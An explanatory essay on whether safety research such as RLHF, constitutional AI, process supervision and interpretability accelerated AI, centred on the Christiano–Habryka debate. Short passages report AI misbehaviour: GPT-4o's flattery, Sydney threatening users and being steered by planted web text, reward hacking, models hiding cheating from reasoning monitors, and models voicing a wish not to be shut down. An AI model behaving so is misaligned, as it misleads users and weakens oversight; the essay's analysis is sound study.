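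The experiment also gives some idea of how much reinforcement learning added to imitation. The full InstructGPT won 73% of the time against a model of the same size that had only learned from the contractors' example answers. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks with written instructions, an approach other researchers had developed without human comparisons. The resulting models did slightly worse than the imitation model. Other methods could therefore make GPT-3 follow instructions, but RLHF was clearly the best of those they tried.

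The safety gains were real but narrower:

- On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.
- It produced about 25% less toxic text when the instructions asked for respectful language. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and with a request for toxic language it was much *more* toxic than GPT-3.
- It was no less biased on two standard benchmarks.

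Ouyang and colleagues thought the model's greatest limitation was perhaps that it usually did what the user asked, even when that could cause harm. They had told the contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user when ranking answers for training, and to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. The resulting product mostly did what customers wanted, with safety improvements where customers' wishes and safety coincided.

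They also reported an alignment tax. Plain RLHF made the model worse than GPT-3 on several benchmarks, including two reading comprehension tests, a common-sense test and translation from French to English. To reduce the losses, they added a term to the training objective that rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. This raised the common-sense score above GPT-3's, but reading comprehension and translation remained somewhat worse. They wanted a low tax for safety, because a high one would encourage people to use models that were more capable but lacked this training.

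The method also took little computation. The final training of the largest model used less than 2% of what had gone into GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers, spending more on alignment was better value than training a bigger model, which was a commercial reason to use the method.

Anthropic, which Amodei and other former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021, described its own assistant a month later in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Anthropic added harmlessness training, which InstructGPT lacked. It used one set of conversations to train for helpfulness. In the other, paid workers tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the worse of two replies to teach the reward model what to avoid. The two aims conflicted so strongly that a reward model trained on one set did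 much worse than chance on the other, but a model trained on both could learn when to help and when to refuse. Anthropic also retrained its models about once a week on new comparisons, which improved them considerably.

Bai and colleagues found a large "alignment tax" in small models, whose benchmark scores fell after training on human feedback. Their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters instead showed an "alignment bonus". After training, these models did better on benchmarks when given no worked examples, and equally well when given some. The same conversational training also improved the programming of models specialised for code, presumably because they followed instructions better. Bai and colleagues argued that there was little reason to release a model without such training.

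The two teams' results overlap on only a few benchmarks, so they are less contradictory than they look. Both teams eventually reported a gain on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. InstructGPT remained worse on some reading comprehension and translation tests, which Anthropic did not include in its comparison. The evidence from 2022 therefore supports a modest gain on some standard tests, a small loss on others, and a very large improvement in how people judged the answers. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who wrote that year that preference learning often advances general capabilities, would count that improvement as a capability gain too.

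### What went into ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, and could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster. OpenAI trained ChatGPT much as it had trained InstructGPT, except that the contractors wrote and ranked conversations. Many of ChatGPT's other ingredients were unrelated to the safety agenda.

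| Ingredient | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Scores fitted to comparisons | Statistics, and later research on ranking search results |
| Human comparisons as a reward for deep neural networks | Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, 2017 |
| Versions for language models, and reliable human ratings | OpenAI's safety researchers, 2018–2020 |
| The penalty for drifting | Earlier research on generating music and dialogue |
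| A much stronger pretrained model | OpenAI's work on larger language models |
| Realistic requests | Customers of OpenAI's earlier models |
| A chat window, free to the public | OpenAI's decisions about the product |

Safety researchers' clearest contribution was to keep working on the method between 2015 and 2020, when it had little commercial value. They showed that human comparisons were affordable, applied them to language models and learned how to collect good ones. From 2020, safety work is harder to separate from product work because the same people often did both. Companies were already fine-tuning models on human data for their own purposes, as Ouyang and colleagues pointed out, so product teams would have had some way to improve GPT-3 without RLHF.

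People who know this history well still disagree about how much RLHF mattered to ChatGPT's success. Christiano gives most of the credit to the chat format, easy access and years of progress that the public had not noticed. He thinks training the model to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. His critics reply that RLHF let OpenAI control what the chatbot said, and that offensive or bizarre answers had ruined earlier chatbots.

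### AI feedback and simpler training

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, and comparing harmful answers is unpleasant work. In December 2022 Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, which replaces human judgements about harm with a model's. The developers write a list of principles. A model drafts answers to provocative requests, then uses a principle to criticise and revise each draft, and the developers fine-tune it on the revisions. A model then compares pairs of answers using the principles, and the developers train the reward model on its choices. Anthropic still collected human comparisons for helpfulness.

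Like RLHF, this work by safety-minded researchers also made a product cheaper to build. Anthropic has continued to use the method for its Claude models. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution and said that Claude uses the document to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses.

Academic researchers made the next simplification. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford University introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. It relies on a fact about the objective with the drift penalty. For any reward model, the best possible result multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(*r*/β) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Developers can therefore work backwards, from the change in an answer's probability to the reward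 that would justify it. If *R* is the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = *R*(A)^β / (*R*(A)^β + *R*(B)^β)

Suppose training has doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of B. With β at 0.5, the model implicitly predicts that a person would choose A two times out of three. Developers adjust the language model itself until such predictions match the choices people made. DPO keeps the safety researchers' comparisons and drift penalty but drops the reinforcement learning. Meta used it for its Llama 3 models in 2024.

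### Human feedback beside checkable answers

Since late 2024 the most visible gains in mathematics and programming have come from rewards based on automatic checks rather than human opinion. A computer can check the output when a problem has a known answer or when tests can show whether a program works. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained an experimental model called R1-Zero this way, and its success rate on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 16% to 71%. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models partly because a system can learn to exploit their errors, as the overtrained summarisers had done.

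When DeepSeek prepared its public model, R1, in January 2025, it added a last stage in which reward models scored general answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Much of the training for reasoning now uses checkable rewards, but preference learning remains useful where nobody can write down the correct answer, such as in setting tone, exercising judgement and deciding when to refuse.

OpenAI unintentionally demonstrated this in April 2025, when an update made its GPT-4o model so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting the flattery. Human feedback was still shaping one of the most widely used AI products, and it still had the weakness that Stiennon and colleagues measured in 2020.

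AI companies also spend heavily on human data. Scale AI, which sold OpenAI the ratings for its 2019 experiments, received $14.3 billion from Meta in June 2025 for a 49% stake. Reuters reported that Scale AI's competitor Surge AI had more than $1 billion in revenue in 2024. Both figures overstate the market for preference comparisons, because these companies also sell example answers, expert-written problems and tests of finished models, and Scale AI began by labelling images for self-driving cars. AI companies rarely disclose how much they spend on each service, so the share that goes to comparisons like those Christiano and colleagues collected in 2017 is unknown.

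## How much did research on human feedback speed up AI?

Guesses about the speedup range from a few days to a couple of months. Most come from an early 2023 argument between Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Christiano had published an essay defending his work on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. Habryka replied that ChatGPT, then about two months old, had just shown how much commercial value that work created. Neither had a worked-out model, and their numbers are best read as a record of what they disagreed about.

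### Habryka's $10 billion

Habryka thought ChatGPT should count as roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, beyond what GPT-3 had already attracted. ChatGPT had raised OpenAI's valuation and set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed most of this effect to RLHF because he considered it the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

Christiano found the figure unreasonable. He argued that equally generous estimates of the effects of GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's research and Microsoft's willingness to invest would add up to far more than the variation in AI investment that needed explaining.

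Habryka estimated how much AI investment varied because of the success of particular products. He put total investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, with about $100 billion going to startups and other new organisations and the rest spent inside large companies. He guessed that the total varied by about 50% from year to year, and that half of this variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, was due to the success of particular products. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that half, which he thought fair for the most successful AI product of the last few years.

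Christiano then offered a point in Habryka's defence that made the claim less extreme than it had sounded. When independent causes combine, their variances (the squares of their typical effects) add up to the total variance, but their typical effects can add up to more than the typical total effect. If investment typically swings by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes can each have a typical effect of $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

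Another commenter thought the estimate of total AI spending was too high. If four technology companies each spent $50 billion on AI, and each employee cost $300,000 in salary plus twice that in equipment, each company would need about 55,000 people working on AI, out of a workforce of perhaps 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter guessed that the big companies spent $50 billion combined. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for startups gives a total of $150 billion, which raises ChatGPT's share to almost 7%.

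### From dollars to weeks

The dispute over the $10 billion largely ended once Habryka gave his total of $200 billion to $500 billion. The $10 billion is 2% to 5% of that total, and Christiano was happy to accept an increase of that size. He guessed that it would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) one to two weeks closer, or less than one week if the extra money came in a single year.

Christiano did not show his working, but a rough check gives similar figures. If progress were proportional to spending, spending 2% to 5% more for one year would produce an extra 1 to 2.6 weeks of progress. Extra money usually produces less than that, since good researchers are scarce in the short run. If the increase lasts, its effect depends on how fast spending is already growing: a 2% to 5% increase puts spending about 1.5 to 4 weeks ahead of schedule if it doubles every year, or about 1 to 2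 weeks ahead if it triples.

Christiano guessed that the whole ChatGPT release, including effects other than investment, sped up AI by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. He thought investors attracted by ChatGPT would aim more directly at AGI than most AI investors do, so he gave their money three to five times as much weight. Multiplying Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks for investment alone by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka added the rest because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, and because he expected one round of investment to attract another.

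Much later, Christiano added a footnote to his essay, partly because readers had drawn such different conclusions from it. His wild guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had made him one of the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, though not one of the top 10. He also guessed that this work had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years, and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. These two estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

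The footnote and the ChatGPT estimates measure different things. Estimating RLHF's effect from ChatGPT's also requires knowing what share of ChatGPT's effect depended on RLHF. Habryka put that share at half or more. Christiano gave no percentage, but he thought supervised training, in which a model imitates good examples, would have had a very similar effect. The table uses 10% to represent his view.

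| Share due to RLHF | If ChatGPT saved 1–4 weeks (Christiano) | If ChatGPT saved 8–16 weeks (Habryka) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1–3 days | 6–11 days |
| 50% | 4–14 days | 28–56 days |

The estimate depends most on the share of ChatGPT's effect credited to RLHF, because that share could be close to zero. If OpenAI could have released an equally popular chatbot without RLHF, then RLHF barely sped up AI, however important ChatGPT was. Total investment, which took up much of the argument, changes the result only by a factor of 2.5. The research deserves less credit than the technique, because the work of 2017 to 2020 sped up ChatGPT only if nobody else would have had the method ready by 2022.

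Nobody will be able to check these claims by watching when AGI arrives, because the date is too uncertain to reveal a difference of a few weeks. In a later interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Christiano gave very advanced AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040.

### Would supervised training have been enough?

The closest comparison is between two OpenAI models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate examples written by people, along with the model's own answers that reviewers had rated highly. It trained text-davinci-003, released days before ChatGPT, with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement.

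Commenters pointed out that OpenAI might have changed other things between the two models, such as the data. The older model had also already learned from human ratings, so the comparison shows the effect of reinforcement learning rather than of human feedback. Much of the safety researchers' contribution was collecting reliable human judgements, which were used to train both models. OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments, in which the full method clearly beat pure imitation, come closer to answering the question.

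John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in May 2024 that he didn't think one round of training on human-written text would have been enough, because it is hard to train a model to fit text that differs from what it would produce itself. He thought several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers could have got "pretty close". This mostly supports Christiano. But Schulman called the alternative non-trivial and said it would look a bit more like reinforcement learning, and people who correct a model's answers are surely giving it feedback.

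Habryka's better argument was that writing examples to stop a chatbot from saying controversial things, the biggest problem with earlier chatbots, would have been much more laborious than using RLHF. Another commenter suggested that RLHF might do little to improve good answers but a lot to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely on how well it avoids bad answers. Christiano replied that examples also give developers quite fine control, and that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because the underlying models were far weaker.

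OpenAI built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, a stronger model than GPT-3 that finished training in early 2022 and was good at both language and code. Habryka was therefore wrong to say that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Schulman told Patel that the chat format had also helped with the training. Contractors had struggled with the vague task of completing a text helpfully, but they had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should talk, so the model had a more coherent personality.

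RLHF was clearly not sufficient for ChatGPT's success, because text-davinci-003 had the same general kind of training and caused no comparable sensation. OpenAI offered that model to developers instead of putting it in a free chat window. Schulman thought that with a chat window it would have come fairly close to ChatGPT, though it was less accurate about facts and about its own limits. RLHF may still have been necessary, because a chatbot that embarrassed its maker in the first week would probably not have spread so fast.

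Users' impressions are mixed evidence on how much RLHF improved ChatGPT. One commenter had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 with unimpressive results, and found ChatGPT qualitatively better at conversation on the day it came out. Another thought the main change was that ChatGPT kept track of more of the conversation, and did not think this had anything to do with RLHF.

Christiano expected RLHF to become more important over time, and Schulman's later remarks are consistent with that. In May 2024, the then-current version of GPT-4 scored about 100 Elo points higher than the original, which means people preferred its answers in about 64% of direct comparisons. Schulman attributed most of this gain to post-training, which includes RLHF but also better data and many other changes.

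### Sydney as a test case

A few weeks into the argument, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. The chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, and it insulted and threatened some users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it on chat transcripts without RLHF. Habryka concluded that this was the next best alternative to RLHF, and that it was "economically unviable". He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix the chatbot.

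Others doubted that Sydney was a fair example of training without RLHF. One commenter observed that it repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and LaMDA, an earlier Google chatbot, did not, although they were also trained without RLHF. Perhaps Microsoft had just used poor data. Habryka found this plausible but remained sceptical and proposed a bet. Sydney also read web pages, and some users planted text online to steer it, a kind of attack that ChatGPT did not face at the time. Character.AI, a popular service for talking to invented characters, looked like a counterexample because it seemed to rely mostly on prompts and training on dialogue, though its developers might have used RLHF as well.

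Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that the Bing chatbot had been running on GPT-4, but did not say how it had fine-tuned the model. Branwen's guess about RLHF therefore remained unconfirmed. The announcement also showed that Sydney and ChatGPT were built on different models, which makes the comparison between them harder to interpret.

Schulman's account weakens the claim further. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and its first fine-tuned versions went through the company's full instruction-following training, including reinforcement learning. They were occasionally amazing, but they also made things up and sometimes gave what Schulman called "pretty unhinged outputs". Early GPT-4 could evidently misbehave even with RLHF. Microsoft also kept Sydney running after limiting the length of conversations, so "unviable" was too strong.

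### Who else would have built it?

Habryka thought the record showed that RLHF was not inevitable. About two and a half years passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT (he put it at one and a half), and Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab he knew of with its own RLHF process. He did not count Anthropic as independent evidence because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human preferences, in September 2022, but Geoffrey Irving had moved there after leading the early language work at OpenAI, so the best-known teams all had roots in the same small group.

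That is also roughly what one would see if the group had simply started early, when the method had little commercial value and others had no reason to hurry. Christiano named Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who turned to language models after GPT-3's success, as someone who would have arrived at the method anyway. This fits what Schulman told Patel. After GPT-3, his team met to see what they could do with language models. They built a system that answered questions by browsing the web, and chat was the natural next step because people want to ask follow-up questions.

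Habryka objected that Schulman was also motivated by safety. He thought Schulman would not have worked on RLHF if somebody had argued forcefully that it was removing a commercial bottleneck. Christiano doubted this because he believed Schulman wanted to make useful things.

A later remark by Schulman can support either side. TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a summary of an interview he gave after leaving OpenAI, quotes him as thinking that "with full hindsight" a few people could have reached GPT-3.5's level in 2018 or 2019. If it was that easy, somebody would presumably have done it before long. Yet nobody did for several years, which suggests that a feasible and valuable product can go unbuilt for that long. Hindsight also includes knowing which methods work, which researchers first had to find out.

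Habryka complained that for two years people had defended their work on RLHF to him by saying it probably wouldn't happen otherwise, and now they were saying it would have happened anyway. Another commenter took the second claim to mean that the work had been neutral overall. Christiano answered that nearly all research just makes things happen sooner and somewhat differently, and that this can matter a great deal. He said he had never thought that RLHF would otherwise go undone. His team had worked on it before it was commercially important, he said, and without them others would have done it later, when it was.

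This reply is consistent, but if the early start brought forward the benefits to safety, it may also have brought forward the product, unless other teams would have caught up by the time RLHF was commercially valuable. Christiano's case therefore depends on RLHF having been ahead of demand. It was ahead from 2017 to 2020, but it is harder to say that it still was in 2022.

He also conceded that the most compelling argument against the value of the work was that the more advanced methods it was meant to prepare for did not work well on models as small as GPT-3, so safety researchers could have waited for someone else to build RLHF. He thought there was a better argument that they had done harm by helping to train large language models at all than by developing RLHF. The estimates for RLHF leave out that harm.

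### The overhang argument

Christiano thought that even if avoiding RLHF would have slowed AI down, the delay would have been worth less than it seemed. People would have underestimated language models for longer, so progress would have been slower for a while, then faster and more abrupt once they noticed their mistake. Similarly, if companies spend little now, they have more room to increase spending suddenly later, and he would much rather have the decisive training runs cost $10 billion than $1 billion. He also expected most of the effective safety work to happen when researchers had systems close to being dangerous, which makes a slow approach at the end more valuable than a delay at the start. He thought these effects together cancel most of the benefit of slowing down. If they cancel three quarters of it, an acceleration of four to eight weeks counts as only one or two weeks.

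In his view, the gap between what models could do and what people believed they could do would have closed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have raised public awareness just as much on its own, ChatGPT brought that awareness forward by at most 15 weeks. It must have brought AGI forward by less, since only part of AI progress depends on public excitement, so Habryka's upper figure of 16 weeks looks too high. But this limit holds only if, without ChatGPT, GPT-4 would have come out on the same day and been just as easy to use. We also can't infer much from it about RLHF in particular, because OpenAI had used RLHF on GPT-4 too.

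One commenter replied that it would be better still if people discovered what the models could do and then decided not to rush. More advanced AI might help safety researchers, but it would also help reckless developers and be harder to trust. An overhang is a problem only if somebody eventually uses it, and Christiano assumed that somebody would.

Habryka worried most about the number of companies in the race, which an overhang doesn't offset. He considered Google and Microsoft much less careful than the existing AGI labs, and expected regulation to be harder with both of them fully committed. A company that reorganises itself around AI earlier than it otherwise would have won't later undo the change. Another commenter thought regulation could instead become easier, since large companies often welcome rules that their smaller rivals can't afford, and a run of startling products might make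 the public want regulation.

### Nielsen's criticism

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen argued that "practical alignment work is extremely accelerationist". He compared ChatGPT with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and that users quickly taught to post racist messages. If ChatGPT had behaved like that, he thought, AI would still be getting minor mentions on page 19 of *The New York Times*. He also argued that nobody would build nuclear bombs if they went off at random. In his view, alignment researchers make AI systems attractive to customers, investors and governments by making them controllable. He admired Christiano's essay but thought it only partly addressed this problem.

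Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, mainly discounts the benefits of the research and does not estimate how many weeks it sped up AI. Other people can strip the safeguards from a model, or use the same techniques to build one that follows very different wishes. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent a few hundred dollars fine-tuning an open model and made it far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. He argues that even a perfectly controlled superintelligence (ASI) would give whoever controlled it the power to discover cheap and terrible weapons. Nielsen considers this power the fundamental danger, and thinks alignment work brings it closer without reducing it.

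In 2023 he was torn, because he also thought that researchers learn most from practical work on real systems, a conflict he called the "alignment dilemma". RLHF had played a crucial role in the launch of ChatGPT, which had helped start a furious race. By 2025 he had largely made up his mind that an additional person should almost never choose to work on alignment, which he now described as "market-supplied safety", the kind companies will pay for anyway. He believed that many of the people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic had made human extinction or something similar more likely, and said he had never hoped so desperately to be wrong.

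The point about the market weakens the charge of acceleration, because if companies can always find people to do this work, a researcher who refuses will hardly slow them down. Nielsen can answer that the researcher would do more good elsewhere, for example by working on governance, but that objection is about wasted effort rather than acceleration. The point about the market also fits 2025 much better than 2017, when few people inside or outside companies wanted to train models on human judgements.

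Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that if a single superintelligence is going to dominate the world, whether it is aligned matters more than anything else. Nielsen replied that even then the market would probably supply the alignment research. He thought that alignment research so far had probably brought superintelligence closer while making it less likely that there would be only one.

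### What safety gained in return

Christiano justified the research mainly by what it let safety researchers do next. Once RLHF worked, they could test predictions about how it would fail. For example, they could deliberately train a model with a weak evaluator, then use a stronger one to check whether the model had learned to mislead the weak one. They also gained experience turning theoretical proposals into working systems. He thought a safety community that avoided every useful problem would predictably struggle to put its methods into practice later.

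Some critics thought RLHF made safety research harder by hiding problems, since a model that has learned to look good shows fewer signs of them. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that if it had not been developed, companies would have hidden the same signs with cruder fixes. He did not believe that superficial problems force anyone to look for deep solutions.

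Others suspected that RLHF produces more dangerous models than imitation, citing experiments at Anthropic in which models trained with RLHF expressed a wish not to be shut down. But large models that had only been pretrained behaved much the same way, so RLHF can't be the whole explanation. Christiano thought that equally useful models probably differed little in danger, and that only experiments would settle the question.

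He accepted that if training on human judgements cannot work for dangerous systems, even in improved forms, then most of the benefits he listed are not real. But he thought that nearly all the arguments for this conclusion applied only to systems beyond human level, and that nobody knew how far beyond. He considered it an open empirical question whether models will learn to fake good behaviour despite simple countermeasures, and thought the existing arguments might justify a 50% probability that they will, but not 90%.

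Another of Christiano's guesses helps to compare the benefits of this research with the speedup. In a December 2022 discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture, he predicted that worrying evidence would persuade developers to slow down. He expected a delay of three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and one to two years in his typical bad scenario. Suppose that research on RLHF made a one-year delay 2 percentage points more likely by helping people to produce such evidence. The expected delay would be about a week, more than enough to offset the few days of speedup in his footnote. Offsetting the four to eight weeks that follow from Habryka's figures would require an increase of 8 to 15 points, a large effect for one line of work. A smaller increase would be enough if, as Christiano believes, a week of delay near the dangerous period is worth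 several weeks in 2018. Alfour doubted that laboratory evidence would persuade anyone, and thought that a capable AI would not misbehave openly until it expected to succeed. If he is right, this benefit is close to zero and even a few days of speedup would be a net loss.

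## Have other safety directions become capability tools?

RLHF is the best-known safety method to become a commercial technique, but one case is little evidence about safety research in general. People have also complained that work on process supervision, interpretability and benchmarks advances capabilities. In each case it is fairly easy to show that capabilities researchers used the work, but much harder to show that it sped them up.

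### Process supervision

A system rewarded only for results may learn to get them in ways nobody would approve of. For this reason, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a research non-profit, argued in 2022 that developers should supervise a system's process instead of its outcomes. For language models, process supervision means rewarding each correct step of reasoning, while outcome supervision rewards only a correct final answer.

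DeepMind's *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared process and outcome supervision on primary-school maths. Models trained with either method solved about as many problems, but process supervision made them less likely to reach a correct answer through incorrect reasoning. That result would pass even the strict version of the capability-externality test.

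Lightman's team at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and much more human feedback. They started from the pretrained version of GPT-4 and had it write many solutions to each problem in MATH, a collection of competition problems. They trained reward models to rank the solutions, but did not train GPT-4 to write better ones. They then measured how often the top-ranked solution had the right answer.

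In one problem, a fraction equals 2/5, its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator *x*, and the task is to find *x*. The correct solution starts with 5*x* = 2(3*x* − 7), expands this to 5*x* = 6*x* − 14, and gets *x* = 14. Suppose the model makes a mistake in the second step, writes 5*x* = 6*x* − 7 and answers 7. Outcome supervision trains the reward model only on a label that the solution is wrong, while process supervision also labels the step where the mistake occurs. The human labellers in process supervision would also catch a solution that reached 14 through two mistakes that cancel out, which outcome supervision counts as correct.

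The labellers judged about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and OpenAI published their labels as the PRM800K dataset. The team mostly showed the labellers solutions that had wrong answers but were rated highly by the current reward model. In smaller experiments, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient. The reward model scores a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 82%, but if one drops to 20%, the score falls to 17%.

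The process-supervised reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems, choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem. It beat the outcome-supervised model and a majority vote among the answers, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from exams too recent to be in GPT-4's training data, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-supervised model and 61.3% for the vote. Because the two reward models were trained on different data, the team also ran smaller experiments that varied only the kind of supervision, with the large process-supervised model providing the labels instead of humans. Process supervision again did better, at every amount of data tested.

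OpenAI's announcement *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) claimed a "negative alignment tax, at least in the math domain". The experiments support the claim of better capability much more than the claim of better alignment, because every score is a percentage of correct answers. OpenAI only argued for the safety benefit, on the grounds that people can follow approved steps more easily and that a model rewarded for such steps would be less likely to exploit flaws in the reward. Lightman and colleagues never trained the solution-writing model on these rewards, so they could not check how it would behave. Of the two measurements Hendrycks and Mazeika had asked for, the project supplied only the one for capability.

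Other researchers adopted the method mainly to improve mathematical reasoning, as the title of *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) suggests. A common way to automate the labels is to complete a solution many times from a given step and count how often the completions reach the known answer. This is far cheaper than paying people to label the steps. But a step now counts as good because it leads to the right answer, whereas the safety argument relied on a person approving it. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) still describes reinforcement learning for better reasoning as "aligning the model's behavior with human values and goals".

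Process supervision seems to have contributed less to the reasoning models that followed than one might expect. OpenAI has published little about how it trained o1, its first such model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct final answers and for setting out its reasoning in the required format, but not for individual steps.

DeepSeek had tried process reward models, which reward individual reasoning steps, but gave up on them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces the project, lists DeepSeek's reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. A model in training will also exploit a learned judge of steps, which then needs retraining. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that rewarding every step might have kept R1-Zero from learning to correct its own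 mistakes. That is plausible, but hard to check without training a second version with step rewards.

Process reward models now have a smaller role in research. *VeriGate* (2026) describes them as helpful for working out which steps deserve credit but risky as the main reward, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes programmed checks in their place. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains models to find wrong steps in mathematical proofs and compares them with a model trained on PRM800K. A reliable checker of that kind would be closer to the original safety aim than a better problem-solver.

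The safety argument looks weaker than it did in 2023. In 2025, OpenAI researchers including Bowen Baker, a co-author of *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found that penalising a model for thinking about cheating could teach it to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. Rewarding reasoning that looks right to people may therefore make that reasoning less informative.

Even if safety researchers had not worked on rewarding correct steps, somebody would probably have tried it by 2024, because language models were obviously weak at maths. DeepMind's earlier study is poor evidence for this, because it was co-written by Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's early work on RLHF for language models. The better evidence is that rewarding correct final answers turned out to be enough. PRM800K saved other researchers from collecting their own labels and probably sped up academic work on choosing among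 solutions, but DeepSeek's results suggest that strong reasoning models did not depend on it.

### Interpretability and the H3 architecture

Safety researchers hope to use interpretability, which the 2022 list of open problems called transparency, to tell from a model's inner workings whether it is lying or hiding a goal. When Hendrycks and Woodside wrote the list, interpretability work had not yet improved any model, but by the end of the year it had improved at least one.

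In 2022 Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. If a text has mentioned Mrs Featherstone, an induction head helps the model to predict "Featherstone" after the next "Mrs". The researchers argued that these heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. The heads use attention, in which a Transformer (the standard design for language models) compares each word with all the earlier ones. Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts, because doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons.

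State space models avoid this problem by reading a text in order and keeping a running summary of fixed size, but they were worse at language than transformers. To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (*Hungry Hungry Hippos*, 2022) tested them on two toy tasks that resemble what induction heads do. In one, a model reads a row of symbols and, when a special marker appears for the second time, has to recall what followed it the first time. In the other, called associative recall, it reads pairs such as *a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1*, then *a*, and has to answer 2.

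Two existing state space models did badly at this task, so Fu and colleagues designed a new layer, H3, for it. H3 chains two state space models. The first stores the symbol just before the current one. If that symbol was *a*, a multiplication passes the current symbol, 2, to the second model, which stores it. When *a* appears again, another multiplication outputs the 2.

They then trained models of about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text. The last column below shows perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is the same as if there were 20 equally likely options.

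| Model | Induction head task (%) | Associative recall (%) | Perplexity on web text (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | – |
| S4D (state space model) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

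Interpretability's influence is well documented in this case. Fu and colleagues cite the research on induction heads as a reason to care about the two tasks, and the paper introducing Hyena, a successor to H3, credits it as an inspiration. But researchers had already used associative recall as a test for years, the layer's form is loosely based on an older idea called linear attention, and the software that made H3 fast has nothing to do with interpretability.

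The results are mixed too. Designing for the toy tasks seems to have closed most of the gap between the older state space models and the Transformer. But when Fu and colleagues added two ordinary attention layers to each model, Gated State Spaces did almost as well as H3, and both beat the Transformer.

A safety researcher who wrote up H3 as a case study in capability externalities doubted that it would bring powerful AI much closer, because designs of this type seemed unlikely to end up in the best models. That was a reasonable guess, but researchers kept developing the idea after H3. *Zoology* (2023), a study of recall in efficient language models, cites H3, Hyena and the work on induction heads. That year Tri Dao, one of H3's two lead authors, and Albert Gu simplified the design into Mamba, which they also tested on an induction-head task. AI21 Labs and IBM have since released language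 models that combine Mamba layers with attention.

People working on state space models already knew that these models lagged behind Transformers and had good reason to look for the cause. The Anthropic research probably helped them find it sooner, perhaps by some months. The effect on AI as a whole must be much smaller, since most leading models kept using attention.

### Interpretability as a way to train models

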